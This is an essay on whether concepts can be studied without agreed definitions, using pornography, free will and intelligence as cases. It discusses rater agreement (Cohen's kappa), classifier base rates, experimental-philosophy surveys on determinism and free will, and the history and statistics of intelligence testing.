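Philosophers usually want stricter definitions than lawyers do. In *What Is Pornography?*, Rea (2001) complains that the difficulty of defining the word has become an excuse for not trying. He looks for necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning conditions that all pornography meets and nothing else does.

He begins with a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that *Life* magazine printed in October 1996. Most people would agree that the same photograph would have been pornographic in *Hustler*. People did consider it pornographic when it first appeared, in a calendar in the late 1940s, and two states banned it. Neither the viewers' use of a picture for arousal nor the producer's intention to arouse is enough to explain the difference. Generations of American boys used the Sears catalogue for arousal without making it pornographic, and a woman who has an explicit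 photograph taken to arouse her husband is not producing pornography.

Rea also invents two cases. In one, a businessman lets a computer work out what product would sell best on an island where nobody has heard of pornography. The computer starts publishing something very like *Penthouse*, which the businessman never looks at. In the other, islanders find shoes so arousing that magazines full of shoe photographs play exactly the role there that *Penthouse* plays elsewhere. Combining the cases gives a computer with no intentions that publishes pictures of shoes. Rea thinks the result is plainly pornography and a counterexample to all six kinds of definition in the existing literature, because each requires either that pornography be sexually explicit or that somebody mean it to appeal to sexual interests.

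His own definition has two parts. The first says that a person uses a picture, text or performance as pornography if she wants its content to arouse or gratify her sexually and would have little desire to look at it otherwise. He makes an exception for someone who looks partly because she believes the material is meant to foster intimacy between her and the person it shows. The second says that something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. This gives the expected answer about the Monroe photograph, since most of *Hustler*'s readers would use it that way and most of *Life*'s would not.

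Rea's method supports the analogy even if the definition has counterexamples. He starts from cases that he expects nearly everyone to classify the same way, and rejects any definition that gets them wrong. So he relies on people being able to sort the cases before they have a definition. He relies on his own judgment about how people would sort them, though, and a survey could check whether they share his verdicts on the shoe magazines.

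Experts have not agreed on his definition or any other. In *An interdisciplinary definition of pornography*, McKee, Byron and colleagues asked a panel of leading pornography researchers, from fields as different as psychology and film studies, to define pornography. Thirty-six did, and no two definitions were the same. More than three quarters included the word "explicit" and just over half mentioned an intention to arouse, but fewer than half included both.

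These differences affect borderline cases. One panellist noted that a definition requiring explicit sexual acts would exclude *Playboy*. Another defined pornography as any material that sexually arouses people, and accepted that this would include some pictures in *National Geographic*. A definition based only on explicitness may include sex education materials, and one based only on intent to arouse may include romance novels.

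### Measuring agreement

To find out whether people agree about the pictures themselves, a researcher needs a measure of agreement. Counting matching labels exaggerates how much two people have in common, because even people who label images at random will match on some of them. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 images is pornographic:

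| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **First rater: no** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 85 images, so their raw agreement is 0.85. The first rater says yes to 50% of the images and the second to 45%. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to about 22.5% of the images (0.50 × 0.45) and both would say no to about 27.5% (0.50 × 0.55). They would therefore agree on half the images by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve:

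κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each flag 3 images out of 100 and never flag the same one, they still agree that the other 94 are not pornographic. But chance alone would give an agreement of 0.942 (0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97), so kappa is about −0.03.

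Kappa also depends on which images the researcher chooses. Suppose two raters agree on 80 clear cases, half of them pornographic, and effectively toss a coin for each of 20 borderline ones. On average, they will agree on 10 of those 20, so raw agreement for the whole set is 0.90 and kappa is 0.80. For the borderline images alone, kappa is 0. By reporting only one of these kappas, a researcher could make it seem either that people know pornography when they see it or that the word means nothing.

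### What the studies found

The most thorough evidence on how ordinary people use the word "pornography" comes from Kohut's (2014) doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Investigation of the Concept of "Pornography"*, which reports seven studies. Academic definitions drew on 14 different elements, but the undergraduates Kohut asked mostly described pornography as the depiction of sexual behaviour and nudity.

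Kohut also had students rate how pornographic each photograph in a set was, and he found these judgements very reliable. He found no differences between men and women, though one might expect some. Nor did the ratings differ with how much pornography the students had seen, how comfortable they were about sex or how authoritarian they were, which one might also expect to matter.

Kohut then examined which features of the pictures might explain the ratings. He used the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "family resemblance", in which members of a family share some traits with one another, such as a nose or a way of walking, but no single trait is common to all of them. He listed 83 features of the images and gave each image a score based on its features. The scores ranged from 174 to 577 and matched people's judgements imperfectly. The lowest-scoring image was one of the two rated least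 pornographic, but the highest-scoring image was not one of the two rated most pornographic. Twenty-six features of content accounted for 69 to 72% of the variance in the ratings of sexual images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between people's judgements and those predicted from the features.

This result is striking because a Supreme Court justice thought the concept might be indefinable. The students' judgements closely followed the 26 features, even though the students didn't need to know these features and could hardly have listed them with the right weights. Researchers can evidently recover the structure of some concepts from people's judgements, even when the people can't state it.

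A larger survey seems to give the opposite result. McKee and colleagues report that Willoughby and Busby (2016) asked 2,089 people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, which of a series of items they would call pornography. The items included an image of a naked woman posing alone and suggestively, and a major Hollywood film with one graphic sexual encounter. Willoughby and Busby thought their most important finding was how much the answers varied. Answers were consistent for the items that people found most and least pornographic, but opinions differed widely about those in between.

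The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The example of the coin-tossing raters shows that people can agree strongly over a whole set of images while disagreeing deeply about those in the middle. That may not be the whole explanation, since Kohut's photographs appear to have been sexual ones, with no landscapes mixed in to make the task easy. But he measured agreement partly by how well different people's ratings correlated, and a correlation doesn't measure where each person draws the line. Suppose one student rates four pictures 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and another rates them 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but if both call a picture pornography when they rate it 4 or higher, the first applies the word to one picture and the second to all four.

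The surveys also differed in that Kohut's students looked at photographs, while Willoughby and Busby's respondents read descriptions, such as the one of the Hollywood film. Two people who read the same description may picture quite different scenes. Kohut's undergraduates also probably resemble each other more than the 2,089 people recruited online for the other survey do.

The expert panel's answers are also consistent with this, because people can agree about cases while defining the word differently. McKee and colleagues went back to their panel with two competing definitions, and 27 members replied. Of these, 21 agreed that pornography is "sexually explicit materials intended to arouse". The other definition described pornography as "not a thing but a concept", a category that powerful groups use to control the circulation of knowledge and culture, and that changes with place and period.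 Fifteen members agreed with that definition, including 14 who agreed with both.

The two definitions are compatible, though McKee and colleagues had expected otherwise. Someone can think that the word currently covers explicit material intended to arouse, and also that powerful people decided this and may change it. The historian Walter Kendrick gives the example of the nineteenth century, when nobody minded rich, educated men looking at erotica, and it became "pornography" once cheap printing brought it to everyone else. Even near-perfect agreement among students at one Canadian university in the 2010s would not contradict Kendrick, because it doesn't show how people would have sorted the same pictures in 1850.

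### Training and scoring a program

A developer can turn labels like these into an automatic classifier without writing a definition. She gives the program many images that people have labelled. It computes a score for each image from the pixels, using many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers so that the scores match the labels better. She then tests the program on labelled images that were not used in training. If it does well, it has picked up a pattern that extends beyond the training examples.

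Such a score measures only how well a program agrees with the labels it is tested on. The two raters in the table disagreed about 15 images, so a program that reproduced the first rater's labels exactly would score 100% against her and 85% against the second rater. The developer couldn't tell from these figures which was the program's "real" accuracy. A program that receives only the pixels must classify the Monroe photograph the same way whether it appears in *Life* or *Hustler*, so if Rea is right, it must be wrong in one of the two cases. A better definition wouldn't fix this, because the program would still need information about where the photograph appeared.

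Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of pornographic images, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly passes 95% of innocent ones. Now let it loose on 10,000 images of which 1% are pornographic:

- Of the 100 pornographic images, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 innocent images, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495.
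- It raises 590 alarms in all, and 95 of them are right, or about 16%.

If the developer had tested the same program on a set in which half the images were pornographic, 95% of its alarms would have been right. Only the share of pornographic images (the base rate) differs. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the program classifies 95% of the 10,000 images correctly, while one that never flagged anything would get 99% right. To make the alarms trustworthy, the developer mainly has to reduce the false ones. With a specificity of 99.9%, the program would wrongly flag only about 10 non-pornographic images, and about 90% of its alarms would be right.

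The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare. If only one in a hundred of the acts that come before a court is involuntary, a test that correctly classifies 95% of involuntary acts and 95% of voluntary ones would be wrong in about five of every six cases it labels involuntary.

### Agreement and truth

Researchers could repeat all of this with descriptions of human actions, asking people to label each one as free or unfree. If kappa were 0.85 and a program learned to predict the labels for new cases, the researchers would know a good deal about which actions people call free, but it is much less clear that they would know which actions are free.

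Suppose everyone in a community knows where a picture appeared and what its viewers do with it, and they all agree that it isn't pornographic. It is hard to see what further discovery about the picture could show that they are wrong. Philosophers call such a concept response-dependent, meaning that whether it applies to something consists in how certain people respond to it. "Funny" is another example. Several of the accounts of pornography above have this form, though they disagree about whose responses matter. The Miller test refers to the average person, Rea to the intended audience, and the panel's second definition to powerful groups.

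A unanimous verdict can be false even if the concept is response-dependent. Visitors to Rea's island would all wrongly agree that the shoe magazines were harmless, but they could correct the mistake by finding out what the islanders do with the magazines.

Other concepts don't depend on anyone's responses. Most people once classified whales as fish. A survey would have found excellent agreement, and a program trained on the answers would have confidently labelled new whales as fish. The labels were reliable, in that different people gave the same ones, but they were false, and it took anatomy to show this.

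Many people think free will is more like the whale than like pornography, in that everyone can agree on a label and be wrong. John Locke described a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to talk to. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. A hundred observers who didn't know about the lock would all say he was free to leave, and all would be mistaken. In Locke's story, someone could discover the mistake by trying the door. But if free will requires that the past and the laws of nature leave a person more than one option, and determinism is true, then people have been wrong about every action they called free. Their labels would not reveal the mistake, even if they all matched.

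How much this hurts the analogy depends on which meaning of "free will" is meant. If a free act is an uncoerced and informed choice, the case is much like that of the shoe magazines. A hidden blackmailer can fool every observer, but an investigator can find the blackmailer and correct the observers. The same goes for conscious control. If free will is whatever moral responsibility requires, the analogy may fit even better, at least for philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson in tying responsibility to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. An incompatibilist will answer that a person can fail to deserve resentment even if everybody feels it. If free will requires open options or agent causation, agreement among observers' labels is evidence of little more than what people believe.

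Intelligence is more open to scientific testing than either pornography or free will. Teachers' opinions were the first evidence for Binet's scale, but its results were eventually trusted over those opinions. Nobody would trust a pornography classifier over a fully informed public, because there is no further property that the program could have detected and the public missed. The analogy therefore understates what researchers can do with intelligence, where agreement between judges was only the starting point.

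The analogy defeats the argument that a concept can't be studied scientifically without an agreed definition. It doesn't answer Northcott's argument about decisive evidence, which applies even if we accept an incompatibilist definition. But people's labels are useful evidence in the dispute over what "free will" means. If most people still called an action free after learning that earlier causes had made it inevitable, incompatibilists could no longer claim to be defending what everyone means by the word.

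## Whether people agree on which acts are free

Philosophers on both sides have long claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Robert Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" until philosophers talk them out of it with clever arguments, while William Lycan called compatibilism the default position. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) pointed out that nobody had systematically asked ordinary people. The answer also matters to anyone who hopes to study free will through labelled examples, as Kohut studied pornography through labelled pictures, because the method requires people to label the same actions alike.

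### The supercomputer and the twins

Nahmias and his colleagues couldn't simply ask students whether determinism rules out free will, because in early surveys some students defined determinism as "the lack of free will". They told a story instead. In the next century, people discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the future from those laws and the present state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before the birth of a man called Jeremy Hall, the computer deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most of the students, undergraduates in Florida, thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose that it existed anyway. Each student answered one of these questions about one version:

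| What Jeremy does | Does he act of his own free will? | Does he deserve blame or praise? | Could he have chosen not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs the bank | Yes: 16 of 21 (76%) | Yes: 15 of 18 (83%) | Yes: 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Saves the child | Yes: 15 of 22 (68%) | Yes: 16 of 18 (89%) | Yes: 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Goes jogging | Yes: 15 of 19 (79%) | Not asked | Yes: 6 of 14 (43%) |

In every version, most students called Jeremy's act free. But the groups were tiny, so when 16 out of 21 students call it free, the share among all similar students could easily be anywhere from 55% to 90%. Agreement between individuals is also weaker than the majority suggests. If 76% of people call the robbery free, two people picked at random will give it the same label only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if opinion were evenly split.

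Most students in one group said that Jeremy saves the child of his own free will, but most in the other group said he could not have chosen otherwise. If the two groups were alike, at least 30% of students would hold both views, so some people apparently don't think that acting freely requires being able to choose otherwise.

In a second story, without the computer, different families adopt identical twins named Fred and Barney. Fred's genes and selfish adoptive parents cause him to value money above all else, while Barney's genes and kind adoptive parents cause him to value honesty. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000, and after thinking it over, Fred keeps it and Barney returns it. Of 34 students, 26 (76%) said that both men acted of their own free will. From these results, Nahmias and colleagues concluded that incompatibilists who claim common sense supports their view need to provide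 evidence, but did not conclude that people are compatibilists.

### Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, he has to decide that, given everything that came before. In Universe B, the same is true of everything except human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided on something else. Over 90% of the students thought our universe is more like B.

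Some of them then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible. Both majorities can't be right, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, then Bill can't be either. (Nichols and Knobe asked about responsibility because they think "free will" has become philosophers' jargon, and it's unclear what other people mean when they use it.)

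Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill distorts people's judgement. They tested this by comparing two concrete crimes in Universe A. Most students said that a man who cheats on his taxes could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said that a rapist could be. This fits the anger theory, but the results for Jeremy don't, because students called his jogging free at least as often as his robbery, and nobody is angry at a jogger. According to Nahmias and Thompson in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Knobe has since given up the idea that strong emotion explains why people answer abstract and concrete questions differently.

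When Nichols and Knobe told 19 students about the contradiction and asked which judgement they would keep, 10 chose the abstract one and 9 chose to go on blaming Bill. So people who have seen the conflict still don't agree on how to resolve it.

The 86% figure may not be reliable either. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis described the same two universes to 292 people online. Half said a person in Universe A could have free will, and 42% said they could not. A clearer majority, 58% against 30%, said such a person could be blameworthy for doing wrong. Only about half thought our universe was more like B. The question about blame left out the word "fully", but that can't explain why so many more people than in the earlier study thought our own universe was deterministic. The supercomputer story gave much more consistent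 results. In a second study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 76% said Jeremy robs the bank of his own free will, the same percentage as in 2005.

Work in other countries shows a similar split between abstract and concrete questions. *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a survey by Sarkissian and colleagues of 231 students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Between two thirds and three quarters of the students in each place gave the incompatibilist answer when asked about Universe A in the abstract. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages about particular wrongdoers. Overall, people tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he had no alternative or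 was not the ultimate source of his action. How a question is asked seems to matter at least as much as where people live.

### Perfect prediction from brain scans

Several scientists have argued that if a brain scanner could predict our decisions before we were aware of them, we would have to give up our belief in free will. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether people agree. In their story, Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict every decision she makes, with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of making it. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. On election day, they see that she is about to decide to vote for Green for governor, and she does.

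Nahmias and Thompson report that, of 122 students at Georgia State University, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Green of her own free will, and only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if this technology existed. 80% of the students thought such a scanner was possible, so they weren't just dismissing the story as fantasy. But when the neuroscientists secretly altered Jill's brain activity to change her vote, 80% of a second group said that she lacked free will. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found much the same pattern when they replaced the scanner with perfect mind readers. People seem to worry about someone else controlling Jill, and to care much less about whether her decisions are physical.

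This is awkward for anyone who treats perfect prediction as the central issue. Almost half of the physicists in Hossenfelder's conference survey said that a perfect predictor would undermine free will, about four times the share of students who said the scanner would.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that people had accepted the story. They gave it to Americans online and got an even more lopsided result: 94% said that Jill chose freely when the scientists only predicted her vote, and everyone who read the version in which the scientists manipulated her vote said that she did not. But among people who called the predicted vote free, 69% said that she could have voted for someone else even after the telltale brain activity had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became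 aware of her decision. Rose and colleagues call this "intrusion". On their account, people assume that human choices are undetermined, and this assumption overrides the details of the story.

In the story, Jill sometimes changes her mind and the neuroscientists foresee it, so a participant may think that she could have changed her mind about Green and that the scanner would then have shown different activity beforehand. Rose and colleagues anticipated this. In a simpler story, scientists predict that Jill will press a button with her left hand, and participants rated whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right. Agreement averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 when the scientists had caused the movement. A difference in brain activity can't explain the 5.2 average, because participants were asked about someone whose activity was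 exactly the same.

They also had people imagine that the universe starts again from just before Jill decides, and asked how likely she was to use her right hand this time. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69% gave a figure other than 0% or 100%, which suggests that they saw the choice as open. This is weaker evidence, because 48% did the same when the scientists were going to interfere with her choice. Some of those people may simply have been unsure what would happen.

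### Bypassing

Compatibilists make a similar complaint about people who say that nobody in Universe A is responsible. Determinism implies that earlier events cause John's wants and beliefs, and that these help to cause his order. It doesn't imply that he would order French fries no matter what he wanted. Someone who thinks it does has confused determinism with "bypassing", the idea that a person's thoughts and desires have no effect on what she does. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that bypassing would rule out free will, so a person who makes this mistake isn't expressing an opinion about determinism.

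Nahmias and Thompson think this explains much of the disagreement between studies. They propose that people don't hold an agent responsible when they think the behaviour was fully caused by things other than the agent's own reasons. The description of Universe A encourages this view, because decisions there *have* to happen and are contrasted with human decision-making in Universe B, as if nobody in A really decided anything. Jill's story doesn't, and only 21% of the students who read it said that her reasons had no effect on what she did. People who thought such a scanner would make wants and beliefs powerless were also much more likely to deny free will and responsibility (a correlation of 0.59). But the correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. Someone might already believe that a determined person isn't free, and therefore agree, when asked, that the person's wants make no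 difference.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, defends something close to that second reading. He accepts that people say extreme and probably false things about a deterministic universe, for example that people's actions there wouldn't depend on their beliefs and values. But he thinks they really believe this, so researchers shouldn't keep rewriting the story until the answers seem more reasonable. People say that a computer's output in such a universe would still depend on its data and code. They also think that a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. These differences are hard to explain as general confusion about the word "caused".

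The comparison with computers suggests that people would deny free will to an AI system, however sensibly it weighs its options, if they think free choice needs something that determinism would destroy and that computers never had. But participants judged only whether a computer would still work in a deterministic universe, not whether it was free. A better test would describe the same decision twice, once as a person's and once as an AI system's, and ask whether each was free.

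Nadelhoffer and colleagues measured both kinds of misunderstanding. Across their two studies, 585 people who had passed an ordinary comprehension check rated four statements designed to detect bypassing, intrusion or fatalism, the view that an event will happen no matter what anyone does. By the researchers' count, 81% misunderstood determinism. In responses about Universe A, intrusion correlated strongly with calling people free (0.81). In responses to the supercomputer story, people who accepted bypassing tended to deny that Jeremy was free (−0.53). The researchers conclude that we can't tell from the existing surveys whether common sense is compatibilist or incompatibilist.

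The 81% is probably too high, because agreeing with a single statement counted as a misunderstanding. One of the bypassing statements was that it's "not up to John" whether to eat fries. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument leads to that conclusion, and he understands determinism well. One of the intrusion statements was that John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused, which a compatibilist such as David Lewis might accept. When the researchers instead used each person's average over the four statements, the figure fell only to 70%. That is still a lot of confusion, though someone could average above the midpoint by strongly agreeing with two debatable statements and rejecting the two plainly mistaken ones.

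In the comments on Knobe's post, Sam Murray, one of Nadelhoffer's co-authors, added that a fair number of people contradicted themselves, agreeing both that a person will do something no matter what and that there was at least a slight chance he would choose not to. Murray thinks people who haven't studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism, just as they may have none of nuclear fission. Knobe replied that they may have two conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but haven't spent decades trying to reconcile them. Neither could say what evidence would decide between these explanations. Under either explanation, a researcher who makes people choose "free" or "unfree" for a determined act will get answers that depend heavily on how she asks.

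### Everyday cases

Philosophers designed the cases of Jeremy, Bill and Jill to have different answers under different theories of free will, so it's not surprising that people disagree about them. The acts that courts and families argue about weren't designed this way. For example, under most definitions of free will, a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't act freely, because she didn't choose to do it, wasn't aware of it, and couldn't have stopped herself by trying. We should expect nearly everyone to agree that she didn't act freely then, and that she did when she got up the next morning and decided to throw the broken lamp away.

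Coerced acts are harder to classify. A cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint isn't free in the sense of uncoerced choice, but he acts deliberately, with full conscious control, and could refuse. People would probably agree that he isn't to blame, and agree somewhat less about whether he acted of his own free will. They should disagree more about addiction. A smoker who lights up after promising to quit does so on purpose and without coercion, but she may be unable to stop by conscious effort. Like the pictures in the middle of Willoughby and Busby's survey, she meets some conditions fully, some partly, and others not at all.

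Experiments on mind control partly support this picture. In the study by Rose and colleagues, everyone called Jill's vote unfree when scientists took over her brain. If the same people had labelled both of Jill's votes at those rates, their kappa would have been about 0.89. In a study by Alfred Mele that Nahmias and Thompson describe, 79% said that people under a "compliance drug" did not have free will.

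Nichols and Knobe describe another experiment with such a drug, by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley. Kidnappers give a man a drug that makes him unable to disobey, then order him to do something immoral. Participants generally thought he had little responsibility for the act, but more if he had wanted to do it all along. People may likewise judge an addicted smoker more harshly if she is content with her habit than if she hates it.

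### Labels and verdicts

A developer could probably train a program to predict how people label ordinary acts like these. It would learn that people stop calling an act free when someone else takes over, when the agent is unaware of what she is doing, or when her reasons make no difference. It might predict fairly well how a jury will see a defendant. It could also learn to call Jill free when scientists predict her vote and unfree when they manipulate it, which would match about 97% of the labels in the first experiment by Rose and colleagues. But the program would also copy any mistakes in people's labels, just as a program trained when people called whales fish would have labeled whales as fish.

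Some philosophers would answer that people can't be wrong about which acts are free in the way they were wrong about whales. Nahmias and colleagues cite Frank Jackson, who thinks the main issue is whether free action as we ordinarily conceive it exists and is compatible with determinism. He thinks we discover that ordinary conception from how people classify cases. Mele warns that an analysis at odds with what most people say may describe a "philosophical fiction". If the way people use "free" fixes its meaning, then the acts that everybody calls free are free more or less by definition.

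This works well where people agree and know the facts, as they might about the sleepwalker, but badly for determined acts. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reject the related suggestion that "determinism" means whatever people take it to mean, because nearly half of the participants in a further study accepted bypassing, fatalism and intrusion together, and these contradict one another. Such contradictory usage doesn't establish a rule that anyone could apply to a new case.

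Even if people always agreed on which acts to call free, that might not settle whether anyone is free. Over 90% of the students in Utah believed that the past does not completely cause human decisions. If people call acts free only because they believe this, then an act is free, as they use the word, only if the past did not completely cause the decision behind it. Whether any act meets that condition depends on what happens in people's brains.

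## Testing human intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition either, yet psychologists have measured it for more than a century. They started with a practical problem. In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up in class, as Minton (1998) explains in his introduction to Binet's first scale. The commission wanted special classes for these children, so it needed a way to identify them.

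### Binet's scale

The existing methods of identifying slow children were poor. Parents who wanted a child to stay in an ordinary school would insist that he understood everything, while parents who wanted free board and lodging for him in an institution might coach him to seem slow. Doctors listened to the parents and barely looked at the child. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) suspected that a doctor asked to pick the slow children out of a mixed group would make many mistakes.

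Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tried out short tasks on two groups of children, one thought to be normal and the other slow. They kept thirty tasks that clearly separated the groups. One of the easiest is to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and the hardest is to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness". Binet mocked colleagues who invented tests from theory and never tried them in a school.

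Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgement. He thought memory mattered much less, since he had met a girl with very low intelligence whose memory was far better than his own. This view guided his choice of tasks, but he kept a task on the scale only if it worked on real children. He also denied that the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense. Minds can't be laid side by side as lengths can, so the scale could only rank children. In 1908 he and Simon assigned each task to an age. A task belonged at the six-year level, for example, if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it.

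### How to extract a common factor

It makes sense to combine memory, vocabulary and puzzles in one score only if they have something in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had published evidence in 1904 that they do. At a preparatory school for boys, he compared examination results with a ranking of the boys' musical talent and a test of how finely they could tell notes apart. These are the correlations he found:

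| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | | | | | 0.40 |

Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, a review of fairness in testing, researchers have found this pattern in many cultures and populations.

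Spearman thought a common factor might explain the pattern. In his model, each test score has a part that depends on a factor shared by all the tests and a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests correlate only because of the shared factor. Their correlation then equals the product of their "loadings", where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor.

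For example, suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with puzzles and 0.48 with arithmetic, and puzzles correlate 0.42 with arithmetic. Multiplying the two vocabulary correlations and dividing by the third leaves the square of the vocabulary loading:

(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So vocabulary has a loading of 0.8. Puzzles must then have a loading of 0.7 (0.56 / 0.8) and arithmetic 0.6 (0.48 / 0.8). These two loadings also reproduce the remaining correlation, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores, 49% in puzzles and 36% in arithmetic, or about half on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the usual share in real tests at 40 to 60%.

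The perfect fit is not evidence for a common factor, because three unknown loadings can nearly always be chosen to match three correlations. With a fourth test, the one-factor model can fail. If the fourth test correlates 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.5, so it should correlate 0.35 with puzzles and 0.30 with arithmetic. If it doesn't, one factor is not enough.

More generally, there are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the same result each time. For Spearman's four school subjects, pairing Classics with French and English with mathematics gives 0.53, and the other two splits give 0.52 and 0.47, which is a good fit for a sample of a few dozen boys.

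A single factor doesn't fit larger sets of tests so well. Two verbal tests, for instance, usually correlate more than a single factor would imply. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current solution, a hierarchy with g, the general factor, at the top and broad abilities below it. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, such as vocabulary.

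### Boring's remark

After the First World War, Americans were alarmed to learn that army psychologists had put their average "mental age" at about fourteen. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned that an intelligence test differs from a ruler because people know how to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in a heap of bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence.

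The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition, good only as a starting point until further observations allowed psychologists to extend it, and he wished they had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". Some competent army surgeons scored badly on the tests, and he didn't think their scores described their whole minds.

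If Boring's remark is taken as a definition, no intelligence test could ever be wrong, not even one that only measured people's height. Gillies made this objection to Bridgman. But Boring didn't really use the remark as a definition, because he went on to say that each test measures partly intelligence and partly some special ability, which he couldn't say if intelligence were just the score. His remark describes what psychologists have measured so far, but they need other evidence to show that it is intelligence.

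### Reliability

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when repeated. Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies in which 87,408 people took tests of mental ability more than once. For people aged 20 who took a test again five years later, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Scores can remain fairly stable over much longer periods. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, scores at age 11 correlated 0.67 with scores 59 years later and 0.54 with scores 79 years later, when the participants were 90.

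Breit and colleagues found that intelligence has low stability in preschool children, although Boring believed it was largely settled by the age of five. They use a correlation of 0.80 between earlier and later scores as the minimum for decisions about an individual. Children's scores meet this minimum only after the age of seven, and then only over short intervals, whereas adults' scores meet it over more than five years. A school that selects four-year-olds by a test is therefore relying on a ranking that will soon change.

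These correlations reflect how people rank relative to each other, so they wouldn't fall if everyone's reasoning declined equally in old age. Reliability also doesn't show what a test measures, since adult height is even more stable than intelligence scores but isn't a measure of intelligence.

### Predicting grades and job performance

Scores on intelligence tests correlate about 0.5 with school grades, after corrections for measurement error and for samples in which ability varies little. This is a strong correlation by psychology's standards. But Binet kept the tasks that separated slow children from the rest, so a scale like his was almost certain to predict schoolwork, which makes job performance a more independent check.

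In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability correlates 0.51 with job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), below their estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used data from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

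Two corrections account for much of the disagreement. The less controversial one adjusts for error in judging performance. Suppose test scores correlate 0.20 with supervisors' ratings, but two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate only 0.50. Dividing 0.20 by the square root of 0.50 gives 0.28, an estimate of the correlation between test scores and performance itself.

The other correction deals with "range restriction". If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores differ little, and the correlation among employees will be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. The standard formula for the simplest case is

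corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If employees' scores vary two thirds as much as applicants' (u = 1.5), the 0.28 becomes 0.40. The two corrections together have doubled the original correlation.

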